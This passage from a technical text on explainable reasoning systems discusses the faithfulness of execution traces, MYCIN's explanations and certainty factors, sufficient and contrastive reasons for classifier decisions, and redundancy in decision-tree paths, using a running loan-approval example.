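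*A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* (Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz, 2020) presents one such tool, xclingo. The programmer attaches labels and explanatory text to rules, in comments that an ordinary solver ignores. The tool turns these into extra rules, runs clingo on them, and uses the result to build derivation trees in the programmer's own words. The programmer also selects which conclusions to explain and which rules the explanations include, and so may deliberately leave steps out of a tree.

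*Explainable Machine Larning for liver transplantation* (2021) uses xclingo to explain the output of a decision tree. The researchers automatically encoded the tree as two annotated programs, apparently one organised by its nodes and one by its paths. The trace of a single decision can therefore look different depending on how the rules are written.

A related tool, xASP, also explains why statements are false. *Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (Alviano, 2023) presents an improved version, which shows why a statement is true or false in a given answer set, using a graph that starts from as few assumptions as possible. On the loan rules, such a tool could explain why "approve" is false.

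The trees from xclingo show why a conclusion follows from the rules, but they leave out clingo's search for it, including any guesses and dead ends.

Some solvers write a proof log, which lets a separate program check their answers. A satisfiability solver, for example, determines whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a list of conditions. If one does, the solver prints it and anyone can check it. If none does, the solver can write a log in which each line adds a condition that the earlier ones permit, and the last line is a contradiction. A checker, usually a much simpler program than the solver, verifies the log line by line.

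For the loan, one could use a solver to determine whether approval is possible for this applicant. Approval requires a stable income, which requires either 12 months in the job or a pension, and the applicant has neither. If the program approved the loan, the applicant would have to have one of the two, which contradicts the file. The checker can confirm this contradiction without any information about the solver's search. For hard problems, the log can be far too long for anyone to read.

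However, the lender's rules do not contain the second of these conditions. Rules 1 and 2 make 12 months or a pension sufficient for a stable income, but somebody has to add the condition that nothing else is sufficient. The checker assumes this condition, so its approval of the log shows only that the answer follows from the conditions it was given.

### When a trace is faithful

A trace is faithful to the computation behind a decision only if the engine itself writes the trace while it runs and applies the rules correctly, and the wording adds nothing.

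A program that reconstructs the engine's steps afterwards may find a valid derivation that the engine never used. Suppose an applicant has both 14 months in the job and a pension, and the engine approved the loan through rule 1. A reconstruction through rule 2 would be logically correct but would misreport what happened. MYCIN's engine recorded its own history, but separate routines turned that history into answers, and their code relied on assumptions about how the engine worked. Davis admits that almost any change to the engine's control structure required a matching change to these routines. If a maintainer forgot to update them, the explanations could be wrong even though the record was right.

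A bug in the engine can also make the trace cite a rule that the program didn't apply. Suppose rule 1 requires "at least 12 months", but a programmer implements it as "more than 12 months". The program then refuses an applicant with exactly 12 months, and the trace reads "Rule 1 needs at least 12 months. Fact: 12 months. Rule 1 fails."

A careful reader can catch errors of this kind. The history tree that Scott and colleagues print marks RULE009 as having failed on its first condition, which is that the bacterium is gram-negative. But in the accompanying consultation, the bacterium is gram-negative. RULE009 should have failed on its second condition, which requires a round bacterium, because this one is a rod. The error was probably a slip in preparing the figure. A reader needs only the rule and two facts to find it, but few people would check hundreds of lines this way, so an independent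 checker is valuable.

The wording of a trace usually comes from a person. If a programmer labels rule 1 "the applicant has a secure job", the trace will contain a claim that the rule never tests. MYCIN limited this risk by assembling the English version of each rule from templates for about 60 basic components, so the text followed the code. Davis writes that he had to resist the temptation to "dress things up just a bit", and that he put accuracy first when it conflicted with ease of understanding.

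Even accurate templates could produce misleading explanations. A physician might tell MYCIN that a culture came from blood and later read that it came from a normally sterile site. If the physician asked how MYCIN had established this, it replied "You said so", although the physician had mentioned only blood. Davis added a list of the normally sterile sites to the reply so the physician could see the missing inference.

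### Order, failed rules and things not proved

A faithful trace can still be incomplete, and many leave out why the engine tried its rules in a particular order. Clancey (1981) reports in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* that MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, which he calls "completely arbitrary". It might therefore ask about alcoholism before steroids only because RULE535 comes before RULE543. The WHY command could not explain this order, because it only explained how the requested information would be useful. Whoever wrote a rule also chose the order of its conditions, which could reflect a medical strategy that MYCIN could not explain either.

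The order in which the engine tries the rules can also change the decision. If the loan engine tried rule 4 first, it would find that no rule had approved the loan yet and refuse every applicant. The trace would still end with "Rule 4 applies. Decision: refuse." Only the earlier lines show whether the engine tried the other rules first.

A system may record its failed rules without showing them. MYCIN's history tree included them, but Davis's program displayed them only to experts looking for errors, because he thought failed rules would not normally help other users. For a refused loan applicant, though, the failed rules are the most useful part of the trace.

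Davis also shows how a program can go wrong when it draws a conclusion because it could not prove something. To demonstrate how an expert would find a gap in the rule base, he deleted one of MYCIN's rules and ran a case. MYCIN suggested two bacteria, and the expert rejected one, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. That suggestion came from RULE184, which gives weak evidence for *Pseudomonas* if the bacterium is a gram-negative, facultative rod and its category is not known.

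The expert asked how MYCIN had established that the category was not known. The answer was that no rule had established it. RULE050 had failed because the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, and RULE116, which covers meningitis in very young infants, had failed on several conditions. The expert concluded that a rule was missing and started to add one. RULE037, from the earlier consultation, would have fitted this patient exactly. With that rule, MYCIN would have established the category, and RULE184 would have failed.

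Everything in that trace was true, but MYCIN suggested *Pseudomonas* because its rule base lacked a rule, and a user who did not see the failed rules would have had little chance of noticing. The same error could occur in the loan refusal. If the lender meant to count self-employment as stable income but never entered the rule, a self-employed applicant's trace would look just like the trace of a proper refusal. A complete trace of a refusal should therefore list every rule that could have led to approval, with the condition on which each one failed. It should also identify the version of the rule base, so that somebody can check that the list is complete.

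### What two weights tell a reader

Most of MYCIN's rules had a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that states how much the evidence should raise or lower belief in the conclusion. Suppose two rules support the same bacterium, with factors of 0.4 and 0.3. MYCIN combines them as follows:

$$0.4 + 0.3 - (0.4 \times 0.3) = 0.58$$

The second rule closes 30% of the gap between 0.4 and certainty. When a physician asked how MYCIN had reached a conclusion like this, it listed the rules with numbers beside them. The physician could see which rules contributed and that both favoured the conclusion, but not what the 0.58 meant.

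It isn't a probability. Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, shows that a certainty factor can be interpreted as a likelihood ratio $\lambda$, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For positive factors, the relation is

$$\text{CF} = \frac{\lambda - 1}{\lambda}$$

A factor of 0.4 corresponds to a ratio of 1.67, and 0.3 to a ratio of 1.43. Multiplying the ratios gives 2.38, which corresponds to a factor of 0.58. The trace shows 0.58 whether this evidence raised the chance that the bacterium was the cause from 10% to 21% or from 50% to 70%.

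The formula also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, whether the hypothesis is true or false. Heckerman's example is a set of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people died at Chernobyl. If all the reports came from one source, they should count for little more than a single report, but the model counts each in full. Similarly, if the rules with factors of 0.4 and 0.3 both depend on the same laboratory result, the right total may be close to 0.4. The list of rules includes no warning about this.

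The list also doesn't show how the engine combines the numbers. In one of Davis's examples, one rule gives 0.8 for a facultative bacterium and another gives 0.2 against, and subtraction gives a total of 0.6. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the 1984 book on MYCIN, the project changed this method in about 1977 because one contrary rule could outweigh any number of supporting ones. Eight or nine supporting rules might together reach 0.999, but subtracting 0.8 for a single contrary rule left 0.199, just under MYCIN's 0.2 threshold for treating something as known. The new method divides the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two numbers, which gives 0.995 in that case and 0.75 instead of 0.6 in Davis's example. The same list of rules therefore led to different totals before and after the change.

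The threshold of 0.2 is also easy to overlook. One rule with a factor of 0.15 leaves a conclusion unknown, but two such rules together give it a factor of 0.28, which is enough for other rules to use it.

The weights could also combine likelihood with danger. In patients with burns, MYCIN's rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because it often causes fatal infections and resists most common antibiotics. A high number in a trace could therefore mean that a bacterium was likely, or that it would be dangerous to miss.

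In 1979, Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much MYCIN's exact weights mattered by running ten meningitis cases with the weights rounded to coarser scales. With ten intervals between 0 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in one case and the treatment in none. With three intervals, the list changed in five cases and the treatment in one. With two intervals, which allow the values 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. For most of these patients, a rough idea of the weights would have been enough to predict the drugs. The chapter attributes this partly to one drug often covering many organisms. Ten cases is a small sample, though, and a lender that approved every applicant above a fixed score could not expect its decisions to be so stable.

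### Testing a trace for gaps

Replaying a trace is one way to test whether it is complete. A reader recomputes each line using only the trace and the rule base, by hand or with a small separate program. If a line cannot be recomputed, something is missing. The loan refusal passes. The total of 0.58 passes only if the reader also has the formula for combining the factors, and MYCIN's choice of drugs fails because much of it happened outside the rules.

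Replaying a trace cannot show whether the system also used something the trace does not mention. To find out, the tester has to change the facts and run the system itself. The tester deletes a fact that the trace cites, writes down the decision the trace predicts, and compares it with the new decision. The tester should also delete a fact that the trace does not cite, such as the applicant's postcode. The approved applicant in this table has been in the job for 14 months, has no pension and has a debt ratio of 0.35.

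| Change to the file | Decision the trace implies | What a different decision would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicant: delete length of employment | refuse | The system has another route to approval |
| Approved applicant: delete postcode | approve | The system uses a fact that the trace omits |
| Refused applicant: delete debt ratio | refuse | The system treats missing data in a way the trace does not show |
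| Refused applicant: change 9 months to 12 | approve | The trace omits a condition, or the engine misapplies rule 1 |

Deletion works best for approvals, which depend on facts in the file. The refusal depends mostly on missing facts. Deleting the 9 months would leave the applicant with no employment record, so the program would presumably still refuse. Adding the missing facts, as in the last row, is a more informative test.

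A trace can be faithful even when a test gives an unexpected result. Suppose the approved applicant also has a pension, and the engine stopped searching once rule 1 had established a stable income. The trace would cite only the employment. If the tester deleted the employment, the program would still approve the loan, but through rule 2. The original trace would have accurately recorded the route the engine took but omitted the other available route.

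## Finding which facts in the trace made the difference

A faithful trace lists the facts the engine used, including those that did not affect the decision, such as the debt ratio in the loan refusal. Even an engine that stops at the first failed condition can list such facts. If the lender had put the debt ratio first in rule 3, the engine would have tested it, passed it and moved on to the income, so the trace would begin with a fact in the applicant's favour.

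In a system with four rules, a reader can remove such facts by hand. For larger systems, researchers have defined precisely which facts should remain and written programs to find them.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

The definitions treat a program as a classifier, a function $\kappa$ that takes the facts of a case and returns a decision. It doesn't matter how the program computes the decision, so the definitions apply to neural networks as well. Suppose a case has the facts $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and the decision is $c$. A sufficient reason is a set $S$ of these facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are:

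$$\text{for every case } x:\quad \text{if } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S, \text{ then } \kappa(x) = c$$

The set must also be minimal, meaning that it no longer guarantees the decision if you remove any fact. Darwiche and Hirth call such a set a "sufficient reason" in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), while other researchers call it a PI-explanation or an abductive explanation.

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this decision and not another?" It is a minimal set $T$ of facts whose change can alter the decision while the other facts stay as they are:

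$$\text{for some case } x:\quad x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \notin T, \text{ and } \kappa(x) \neq c$$

Suppose the refused applicant's file contains four facts: employed, 9 months in the job, no pension, and a debt ratio of 0.35. Three more months in the job or a pension would bring approval, so the only sufficient reason is {9 months, no pension}, and the contrastive explanations are {months} and {pension}. The debt ratio and employment appear in neither kind of explanation.

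Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations determine each other, because each explanation of one kind is a minimal set of facts that shares at least one fact with every explanation of the other kind. Mathematicians call such a set a minimal hitting set. If a set of fixed facts shares none with some contrastive explanation, all the facts in that explanation are free to change. Changing them can alter the decision, so the fixed facts do not guarantee it. Reiter used the same relation in his work on diagnosing faulty circuits.

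The relation is clearer with a second applicant, who also has 9 months in the job and no pension, but has a debt ratio of 0.50. There are two sufficient reasons for refusal, {debt ratio 0.50} and {9 months, no pension}. To get the loan, the applicant would have to change the debt ratio and one of the other two facts, so the contrastive explanations are {debt ratio, months} and {debt ratio, pension}. The debt ratio alone hits both of these, and so do months and pension together.

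If the engine checks income first and stops when that check fails, the second applicant's trace omits the debt ratio, and trimming a trace cannot add a reason the engine never reached.

### A diagnosis that depends on no symptom

Decision trees are a good test of how much a trace contains beyond the reasons for a decision. A decision tree's trace is the path of questions and answers that a case follows through the tree. Leo Breiman, a statistician who helped develop tree-learning methods, gave trees an "A+" for interpretability in 2001, and many researchers have since treated the path as the explanation. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) argue in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that doing so is a mistake if explanations should be succinct.

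In an extended abstract with the same title, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva use a published nine-feature tree for diagnosing meningococcal disease, the most severe form of meningitis, without invasive tests. Their example patient is over 5 years old, has neither petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin) nor a stiff neck, and lives in a zone coded 0. The patient's path through the tree tests age, petechiae, stiff neck, vomiting and zone, and ends in a diagnosis of the disease.

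This looks like a clinical examination, but the path's only sufficient reason is {over 5, zone 0}. The tree gives the same diagnosis to every patient over 5 in zone 0, with or without symptoms. The contrastive explanations are {age} and {zone}. Every line of the trace is true, yet a physician who read it would probably think that the symptoms had counted, and would miss what looks like a serious fault in the tree. (The abstract gives the patient's vomiting as absent in one place and present in another, but since vomiting is not in the reason, the slip does not affect the diagnosis.)

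The reported redundancy is 77.8%, because the reason omits seven of the nine features. But the path tests only five features, so a reader of the trace would see three unnecessary facts out of five, or 60%.

### How long a path can be

A path can be arbitrarily longer than the sufficient reason for its decision. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has at least one of 20 acceptable guarantees. A tree has to check for them one at a time, approving the loan as soon as it finds one. An applicant who has only the last guarantee gets a path with 19 failed tests and one passed test, but the passed test alone is a sufficient reason. Reordering the tests only changes which applicant gets the long path. Izza and colleagues prove that, for any $m$, every tree that computes "at least one of $m$ conditions holds", even the smallest possible one, has a path with $m$ tests and a sufficient reason with one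 fact.

They also prove which trees have no redundant paths. Rules that contain no unnecessary conditions and never overlap must be able to describe such a tree's decisions, so that exactly one rule applies to each case, and few functions can be described this way.

Any decision tree for the lender's rules must, for some applicants, test a fact that did not matter to the decision. An applicant with 14 months in the job, no pension and a debt ratio of 0.35 has only one sufficient reason for approval, {14 months, 0.35}. An applicant with 9 months, a pension and the same debt ratio also has only one, {pension, 0.35}. A tree without redundancy would need a path for each of these reasons that tested nothing else. But an applicant with 14 months, a pension and a ratio of 0.35 would then fit both paths, and a tree sends each case down exactly one.

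### Redundancy in published and learned trees

Izza and colleagues measured how common redundancy is in practice by training trees on public datasets with two programs. IAI is a recent tool designed to produce interpretable trees, and they limited its trees to six questions per path. ITI is an older tool, and its trees were often much deeper. The researchers counted a path as redundant if it tested at least one feature that was not needed for its reason. On average, 32.1% of the paths in IAI's trees and 46.9% of those in ITI's trees were redundant.

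The results varied a lot between datasets. The ITI figures in this table come from *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) because the 2022 paper repeats the IAI results where the ITI results should be.

| Dataset | IAI: number of paths | IAI: redundant paths | ITI: number of paths | ITI: redundant paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lending (loans) | 23 | 73% | 254 | 69% |
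| german (credit risk) | 13 | 38% | 50 | 46% |
| adult (income) | 42 | 33% | 255 | 75% |
| spambase (spam email) | 32 | 37% | 72 | 76% |
| car (car ratings) | 22 | 86% | 29 | 65% |
| pendigits (handwritten digits) | 61 | 0% | 469 | 25% |
| letter (printed letters) | 64 | 1% | 2,429 | 6% |

The share of paths does not show how many cases are affected, because some paths cover many more cases than others. In ITI's spam tree, the redundant paths covered 98% of all possible combinations of facts. Across all datasets, the average was 20.1% for IAI and 37.7% for ITI. These figures weight every combination equally, even those that never occur, so they don't measure the share of real emails or applicants affected. The number of datasets is also unclear, because the same averages appear for 80 datasets in 2020 and for 67 in 2022.

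Trees drawn by experts for teaching have the same fault. The 2022 paper lists 24 trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, and each has at least one redundant path. In the first tree in the 1984 book by Breiman and three colleagues, two of the four paths are redundant. A tree from a textbook by Poole and Mackworth predicts that a person will skip long messages, and will read short ones that start a new thread or come from a known author. For a short follow-up from a known author, the path includes the fact that the message is a follow-up, but the prediction would be the same if the message started a new thread.

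Some learning programs guarantee an optimal tree, usually one with the best possible balance between accuracy and size, but its paths can still contain redundant tests. In four trees from two such programs, OSDT and GOSDT, between 55% and 75% of the paths contained redundant tests. One path in a tree for tic-tac-toe positions tests five squares, although two of them are enough to determine the prediction.

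The most striking figures come from very deep trees and need careful interpretation. In a tree for thyroid disease, one path has 40 tests, while its sufficient reasons contain five or six features. The paper concludes that redundant features can outnumber relevant ones by more than seven to one. But the dataset has only 21 features, so the path must test some of them repeatedly. Part of the reduction therefore comes from counting each feature once. If five features are sufficient, at most 16 of the 21 could be redundant.

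Huang and Marques-Silva, in *From Decision Trees to Explained Decision Sets*, counted single conditions instead of paths. They trained trees on 44 datasets with a third program, Orange, and replaced each path with a rule containing only a sufficient reason. Roughly 25% of the conditions were unnecessary. For the meningitis tree, the 13 paths became 12 rules with 44 conditions in total. (They give the original total as 75, but the conditions in their table add up to 70.)

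Their results also suggest that paths contain more redundancy when there are few possible decisions. The average share of unnecessary conditions per path was above 20% in 20 of the 23 datasets with two possible decisions, and below 15% in 10 of the 11 datasets with ten or more. With many possible decisions, changing almost any fact may change the decision, so fewer facts are unnecessary. Lenders who only approve or refuse applications are in the group with more redundancy.

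In a shallow tree, 25% is often one or two facts, which a reader can tolerate if they know that some facts may not have affected the decision. But the meningitis tree shows that even a few extra facts can change what a reader believes about the decision.

### Why trees are easy and lists of rules are hard

Finding a sufficient reason in a decision tree takes little work. The program starts with all the facts on the path and tries to free them one at a time, allowing each to take any value. If the tree can then reach a different decision, the program fixes the fact again. If not, it leaves the fact free. For the meningitis patient, Huang and Marques-Silva go through these steps:

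1. The path does not test seizures, gender, headache or coma, so these are free from the start.
2. Free age. A child of 5 or under with no petechiae would get the decision "no", so age must stay fixed.
3. Free petechiae. No path to "no" opens up, so this fact can go.
4. Free stiff neck and then vomiting. Again no path to "no" opens up, so both can go.
5. Free zone. A patient in zone 1 could get the decision "no", so zone must stay fixed.

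One pass is enough because a sufficient set of facts stays sufficient when more facts are added. If the program could not drop age when most other facts were fixed, it can't drop age later, when fewer are fixed.

Each check is quick because a tree lists all its possible paths. A path to another decision is closed if a fixed fact contradicts one of its tests, and open otherwise. The total work is at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. Izza and colleagues needed at most 0.4 seconds to remove the redundancy from a whole IAI tree, while training one took 70 seconds on average.

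The lender's rules are closer to a decision list, in which the program tries rules in order and applies the first one that fits. Checking whether another decision is possible can be very hard with such a list, because a later rule applies only if the case meets that rule's conditions and fails at least one condition of every earlier rule. The ways of failing the earlier rules can conflict, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

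Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, show how hard this is by relating it to the satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether a set of requirements of the form "A or not B or C" can all hold together. No known algorithm solves every instance of this problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Any such set of requirements can be turned into a decision list that has one rule for each requirement, refusing every case that violates it, and a final rule that approves everyone else. The list can approve someone only if all the requirements can hold together, so determining whether anyone can be approved means solving the satisfiability problem. By a related argument, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a sufficient reason for every decision list unless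 P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Finding the facts that made the difference is no easier in a decision set, where the rules have no order. To find a sufficient reason, a program has to show that the chosen facts guarantee the decision in every case, and that dropping any one of them would allow a different decision in some case. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that this task is hard for D<sup>P</sup>, a class of problems that combine these two kinds of question.

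Converting a decision list into a tree would make the reasons easy to find, but Izza and colleagues note that some functions with a short decision list have no comparably short tree.

These results concern the worst case. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva also trained 360 decision lists, each with between 6 and 2,055 rules, on 72 datasets. A satisfiability solver running on a laptop found every sufficient reason and every contrastive explanation for every case in the data, within 30 minutes per list. A lender with a few thousand rules of this kind could probably do the same. Rules that chain through many intermediate conclusions or do arithmetic may be harder, and the experiment did not include them.

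The contrastive explanations were also shorter. They averaged no more than 2.8 features in any dataset, while sufficient reasons averaged up to 15.8. An applicant who wants to know what to change may therefore get a short answer even when the full reason for the refusal is long.

### Several reasons for one decision

When a decision has more than one sufficient reason, someone has to choose which to report. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a college that admits applicants who pass an entrance exam and have at least one of a high grade average, work experience or a previous application. Greg has low grades, but he passed the exam, has work experience and has applied before, so there are two sufficient reasons for admitting him, {exam, work experience} and {exam, applied before}. Susan passed the exam and has high grades, but she has no work experience and has not applied before, so the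 only sufficient reason for admitting her is {exam, high grades}.

Darwiche and Hirth would allow the college to say that it admitted Susan "because" she passed the exam and has high grades. They reserve "because" for decisions with a single sufficient reason, and the decision on Greg has two. The college could instead give Greg the complete reason, which joins all the sufficient reasons with "or". It could also tell him that passing the exam was necessary, since passing is part of both reasons and the decision would have changed if he had failed. In the loan example, the refusal of the applicant with a debt ratio of 0.35 has one sufficient reason, like the decision on Susan, while the refusal of the applicant with a ratio of 0.50 has more than one, like the decision on Greg.

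A reason that made no difference to one person can still be important to an auditor. Suppose a second college also accepts a rich hometown in place of high grades, and Susan comes from one. She now has a second sufficient reason, {exam, rich hometown}. Her admission does not depend on her hometown, since her grades would have been enough. But the exam alone does not guarantee admission, so some applicant who passed it would get in only with a rich hometown. The reasons for Susan's admission are therefore enough to prove that the college's rule can favour applicants from rich hometowns. An auditor would miss this if the trace showed only the route through her grades.

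Reporting every sufficient reason is not always practical, because a single path can contain exponentially many. In one of the trees that Izza and colleagues trained, a path with ten tests had 39 sufficient reasons, each with at most four features. One solution is to report only the reason with the fewest facts, but finding it is NP-hard even for trees, so no polynomial-time method is known.

The smallest reason may not be the most useful one. For the applicant with a debt ratio of 0.50, the smallest reason is {0.50}, and an applicant told only this might pay off some debt and still be refused. Izza and colleagues usually consider only reasons whose facts lie on the path the case followed. That is sensible for explaining a trace, but an applicant would often want to know the other reasons too.

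Two reasons that use the same features can also differ in how informative they are. Izza and colleagues discuss a tree that predicts whether someone will reoffend. For a 25-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes, the sufficient reason is {two priors, age 25}. The ranges on the tree's path show that two or three priors and an age of 25 or under are also sufficient. Two or more priors are enough at that age, because another path gives the same prediction to anyone with at least four. Only this last version gives the full range of prior offences. For the loan, "less than 12 months in the job and no pension" is similarly more informative than "9 months in the job and no pension".

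Some researchers accept a weaker guarantee in return for shorter reasons. A probabilistic reason fixes the decision in most combinations of the other facts, for instance in at least 90% of them. Huang and Marques-Silva show a drawback with a small tree with three features. If the third feature is 2, the tree decides "yes" in 15 of 16 combinations, so this fact alone counts as a reason for "yes". If the first two features are both 1, the tree always decides "no". A case with the values 1, 1 and 2 therefore matches a reason for each answer, although the tree decides "no". This kind of conflict cannot occur with exact sufficient reasons.

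### Combinations that cannot occur

The definition of a sufficient reason covers every combination of facts, even impossible ones. Suppose the lender splits rule 1 into two conditions, "the applicant is employed" and "the applicant has been in the job for at least 12 months". For an approved applicant with 14 months in the job, no pension and a debt ratio of 0.35, the sufficient reason is now {employed, 14 months, 0.35}. It includes "employed" only to rule out an impossible applicant, who is unemployed but has been in the job for 14 months. One of the contrastive explanations, {employed}, describes the same impossible applicant.

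Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, solve this by requiring the reason to guarantee the decision only in possible cases. If $C$ states which cases are possible and $\varphi$ states which cases the program approves, they look for the sufficient reasons of

$$C \rightarrow \varphi$$

This formula is true of every impossible case, so no impossible case can be a counterexample to a proposed reason. Every reason found without the constraint provably contains one found with it, which may be shorter. In the loan example, {14 months, 0.35} is now enough. Existing programs for finding reasons can use the new formula without modification.

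In one example, a company shortlists a graduate who took probability and AI but neither logic nor knowledge representation. If we ignore course requirements, the only sufficient reason for the decision is that the graduate took probability and AI but not logic. Because the university requires probability for the AI course, taking AI but not logic is sufficient.

Gorji and Rubin show that treating impossible cases as refusals produces the longest reasons of the options they compare, because each reason must then rule out the impossible cases as well.

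The shorter reasons are only as reliable as the constraints. Gorji and Rubin also mention two drugs that doctors never prescribe together, so that "drug A and not drug B" shortens to "drug A". If doctors start prescribing them together, drug A may no longer guarantee the decision, even though nobody has edited the program.

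## Tracing the rules back to the reasons for having them

The loan refusal depended on two facts, 9 months of employment and no pension, but those facts count against the applicant only because of the lender's rules. An applicant who accepts every line of the trace can still ask why the lender requires 12 months and not 6. The rule base does not contain the answer, because the engine uses only the number to reach a decision. The builders of MYCIN, the antibiotics program, had the same problem in the late 1970s when they tried to teach students from its rules. Other researchers then built programs that also recorded the reasons for the rules.

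### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's simplest rules was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients under 8 years old. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that a few months after joining the project, he wrote an essay about why this rule was difficult to understand. He knew what all the words meant, but he couldn't see why the rule was correct.

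Clancey's earlier study of MYCIN supplies the steps that the rule leaves out:

1. In a young child, tetracycline binds chemically to growing bone, a process called chelation.
2. This discolours the teeth, and the permanent teeth may be blackened for life.
3. Blackened teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
4. So doctors should not give the drug.

The first two steps are domain knowledge. The third is a value judgement, which people accept so readily that they rarely state it. Together the three steps explain why doctors avoid the drug in young children, but not why the limit is 8. Clancey's 1993 article gives the age as 7. To find out which age is right, a reader would need to know when permanent teeth stop forming, which the chain doesn't include.

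A doctor who knows the chain of reasons behind a rule can also tell when to break it. If a child has a dangerous infection and no other drug will work, the doctor can accept blackened teeth to save the child's life. MYCIN could not make that trade-off because its rule included neither the effect on teeth nor the reason for caring about it.

The experts had reason to leave these steps out, since the steps are the same for every patient and a program gains nothing by working through them each time. Clancey also found that physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or explained them so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they had consciously taken. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, compares such programs to a recipe, which a cook can follow successfully without knowing why it includes baking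 powder.

Other MYCIN rules had the same gap. For serious *Pseudomonas* infections, MYCIN recommended carbenicillin together with a second antibiotic. Wallis and Shortliffe point out in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* that the rule did not give the reason, which is that the two drugs work better in combination. A physician who had to leave one out would not have learned from the rule that the other would work less well alone.

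### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey's main example is RULE543, the "steroids rule". If the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial and the patient is taking corticosteroids, the rule gives some weight to three bacteria: *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1). He identifies three kinds of knowledge behind it:

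- Support is the reason the conclusion follows. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection.
- Structure is the classification that the rule relies on. Steroids are one of several things that make a patient a "compromised host", and the three bacteria belong to a group that is an unusual cause of meningitis.
- Strategy is the reason for considering the rule at a particular point. A physician who is working out what the cause could be should look for factors that widen the list of suspects.

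The rule mixes these together. Its first three conditions mostly determine when MYCIN tries the rule, and only the fourth contains the evidence the rule is about. The rule base lacked most of the structure and did not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

A second rule shows how much a reader has to fill in. It gives weight to the same three bacteria when the patient's white blood cell count is below 2.5. In Clancey's expansion, a low count means the patient has leukopenia, a shortage of white cells. Leukopenia suppresses the immune system, which makes the patient a compromised host. Compromised hosts get infections from organisms already in the body, many of which are gram-negative rods, as are the three bacteria. MYCIN did not use the term "leukopenia".

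This expansion goes up to general ideas before it comes down to particular bacteria. Most people expect first principles to concern smaller things, such as atoms in chemistry. Clancey could also have gone down to how steroids alter the immune system, but he found that people first want to know how a fact fits into the general story of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms.

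He wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis in this way. For the rule linking alcoholism to one bacterium, its explanation was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs, and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. The reader still has to know that this bacterium commonly lives in the throat, and that it can travel in the blood from the lungs to the brain's lining. Most rules supported only one step of the story, and the reader had to assume the rest.

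Not every rule needs an explanation of this sort. Clancey sorts the justifications of MYCIN's rules into four kinds:

| Kind | Example from MYCIN | What justifies the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A gram-negative, anaerobic rod may be *Bacteroides* | The properties of a class of organisms |
| Cause | Steroids make certain infections more likely | A process in the body |
| World fact | A male patient is not pregnant | Common knowledge |
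| Definition | A drug taken by mouth but poorly absorbed was not adequately administered | The meaning of a term |

Three of these kinds of rule need little explanation beyond the name of their kind. For example, someone who asks why a poorly absorbed drug was not "adequately administered" only needs to hear that the phrase means enough of the drug reached the body. Causal rules need more explanation, and some rest on a correlation that nobody understands.

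The same question applies to the lender's first rule. If "stable income" is only a label, the lender should give a reason for using it in rule 3. If the phrase has its ordinary meaning, the lender should be able to produce the data behind the rule.

### The student whose answer was reasonable

GUIDON, a tutoring program that Clancey completed in 1979, made the gap obvious. It taught MYCIN's rules to students, using about 200 additional rules on how to conduct a lesson. The researchers had expected this to be a fairly routine application, since MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands could already explain its reasoning.

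Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, describes an exchange that changed his mind. For a 34-year-old patient with some signs of meningitis, a student suggested the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* and gave the patient's age as evidence. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this conclusion, even though MYCIN had a rule under which an age between 15 and 55 does point to *Neisseria*.

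GUIDON rejected the answer because MYCIN had not yet established other conditions in the rule and so had drawn no conclusion. Nothing in the rule marked age as the condition that bears on *Neisseria*. In a similar-looking rule, a patient who is over 17 and an alcoholic may have an infection with *Diplococcus*. There the age condition only stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, so a student who cited it as evidence would be wrong. A teacher who knows medicine can tell the two rules apart, but they have the same form.

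The student and the program also worked in different orders. The student had thought of meningitis after hearing a few suggestive facts, while MYCIN first had to establish that there was an infection, then that it was meningitis, and then that it was bacterial. So MYCIN could reach good diagnoses and print its steps, yet still be poorly suited to evaluating a person's reasoning.

In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger present a reorganised version of MYCIN that separates the diagnostic strategy from the medical facts. One of its strategic rules is to pursue any unusual causes of a disease, whatever the disease is. Clancey reports that building NEOMYCIN took many hours with the original rule authors to work out what each condition was for. He also compared several leading expert systems, including NEOMYCIN, and found that they represented strategy better than MYCIN did, but that none represented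 support knowledge, the reasons why their rules were true.

### How XPLAIN derived an adviser from principles

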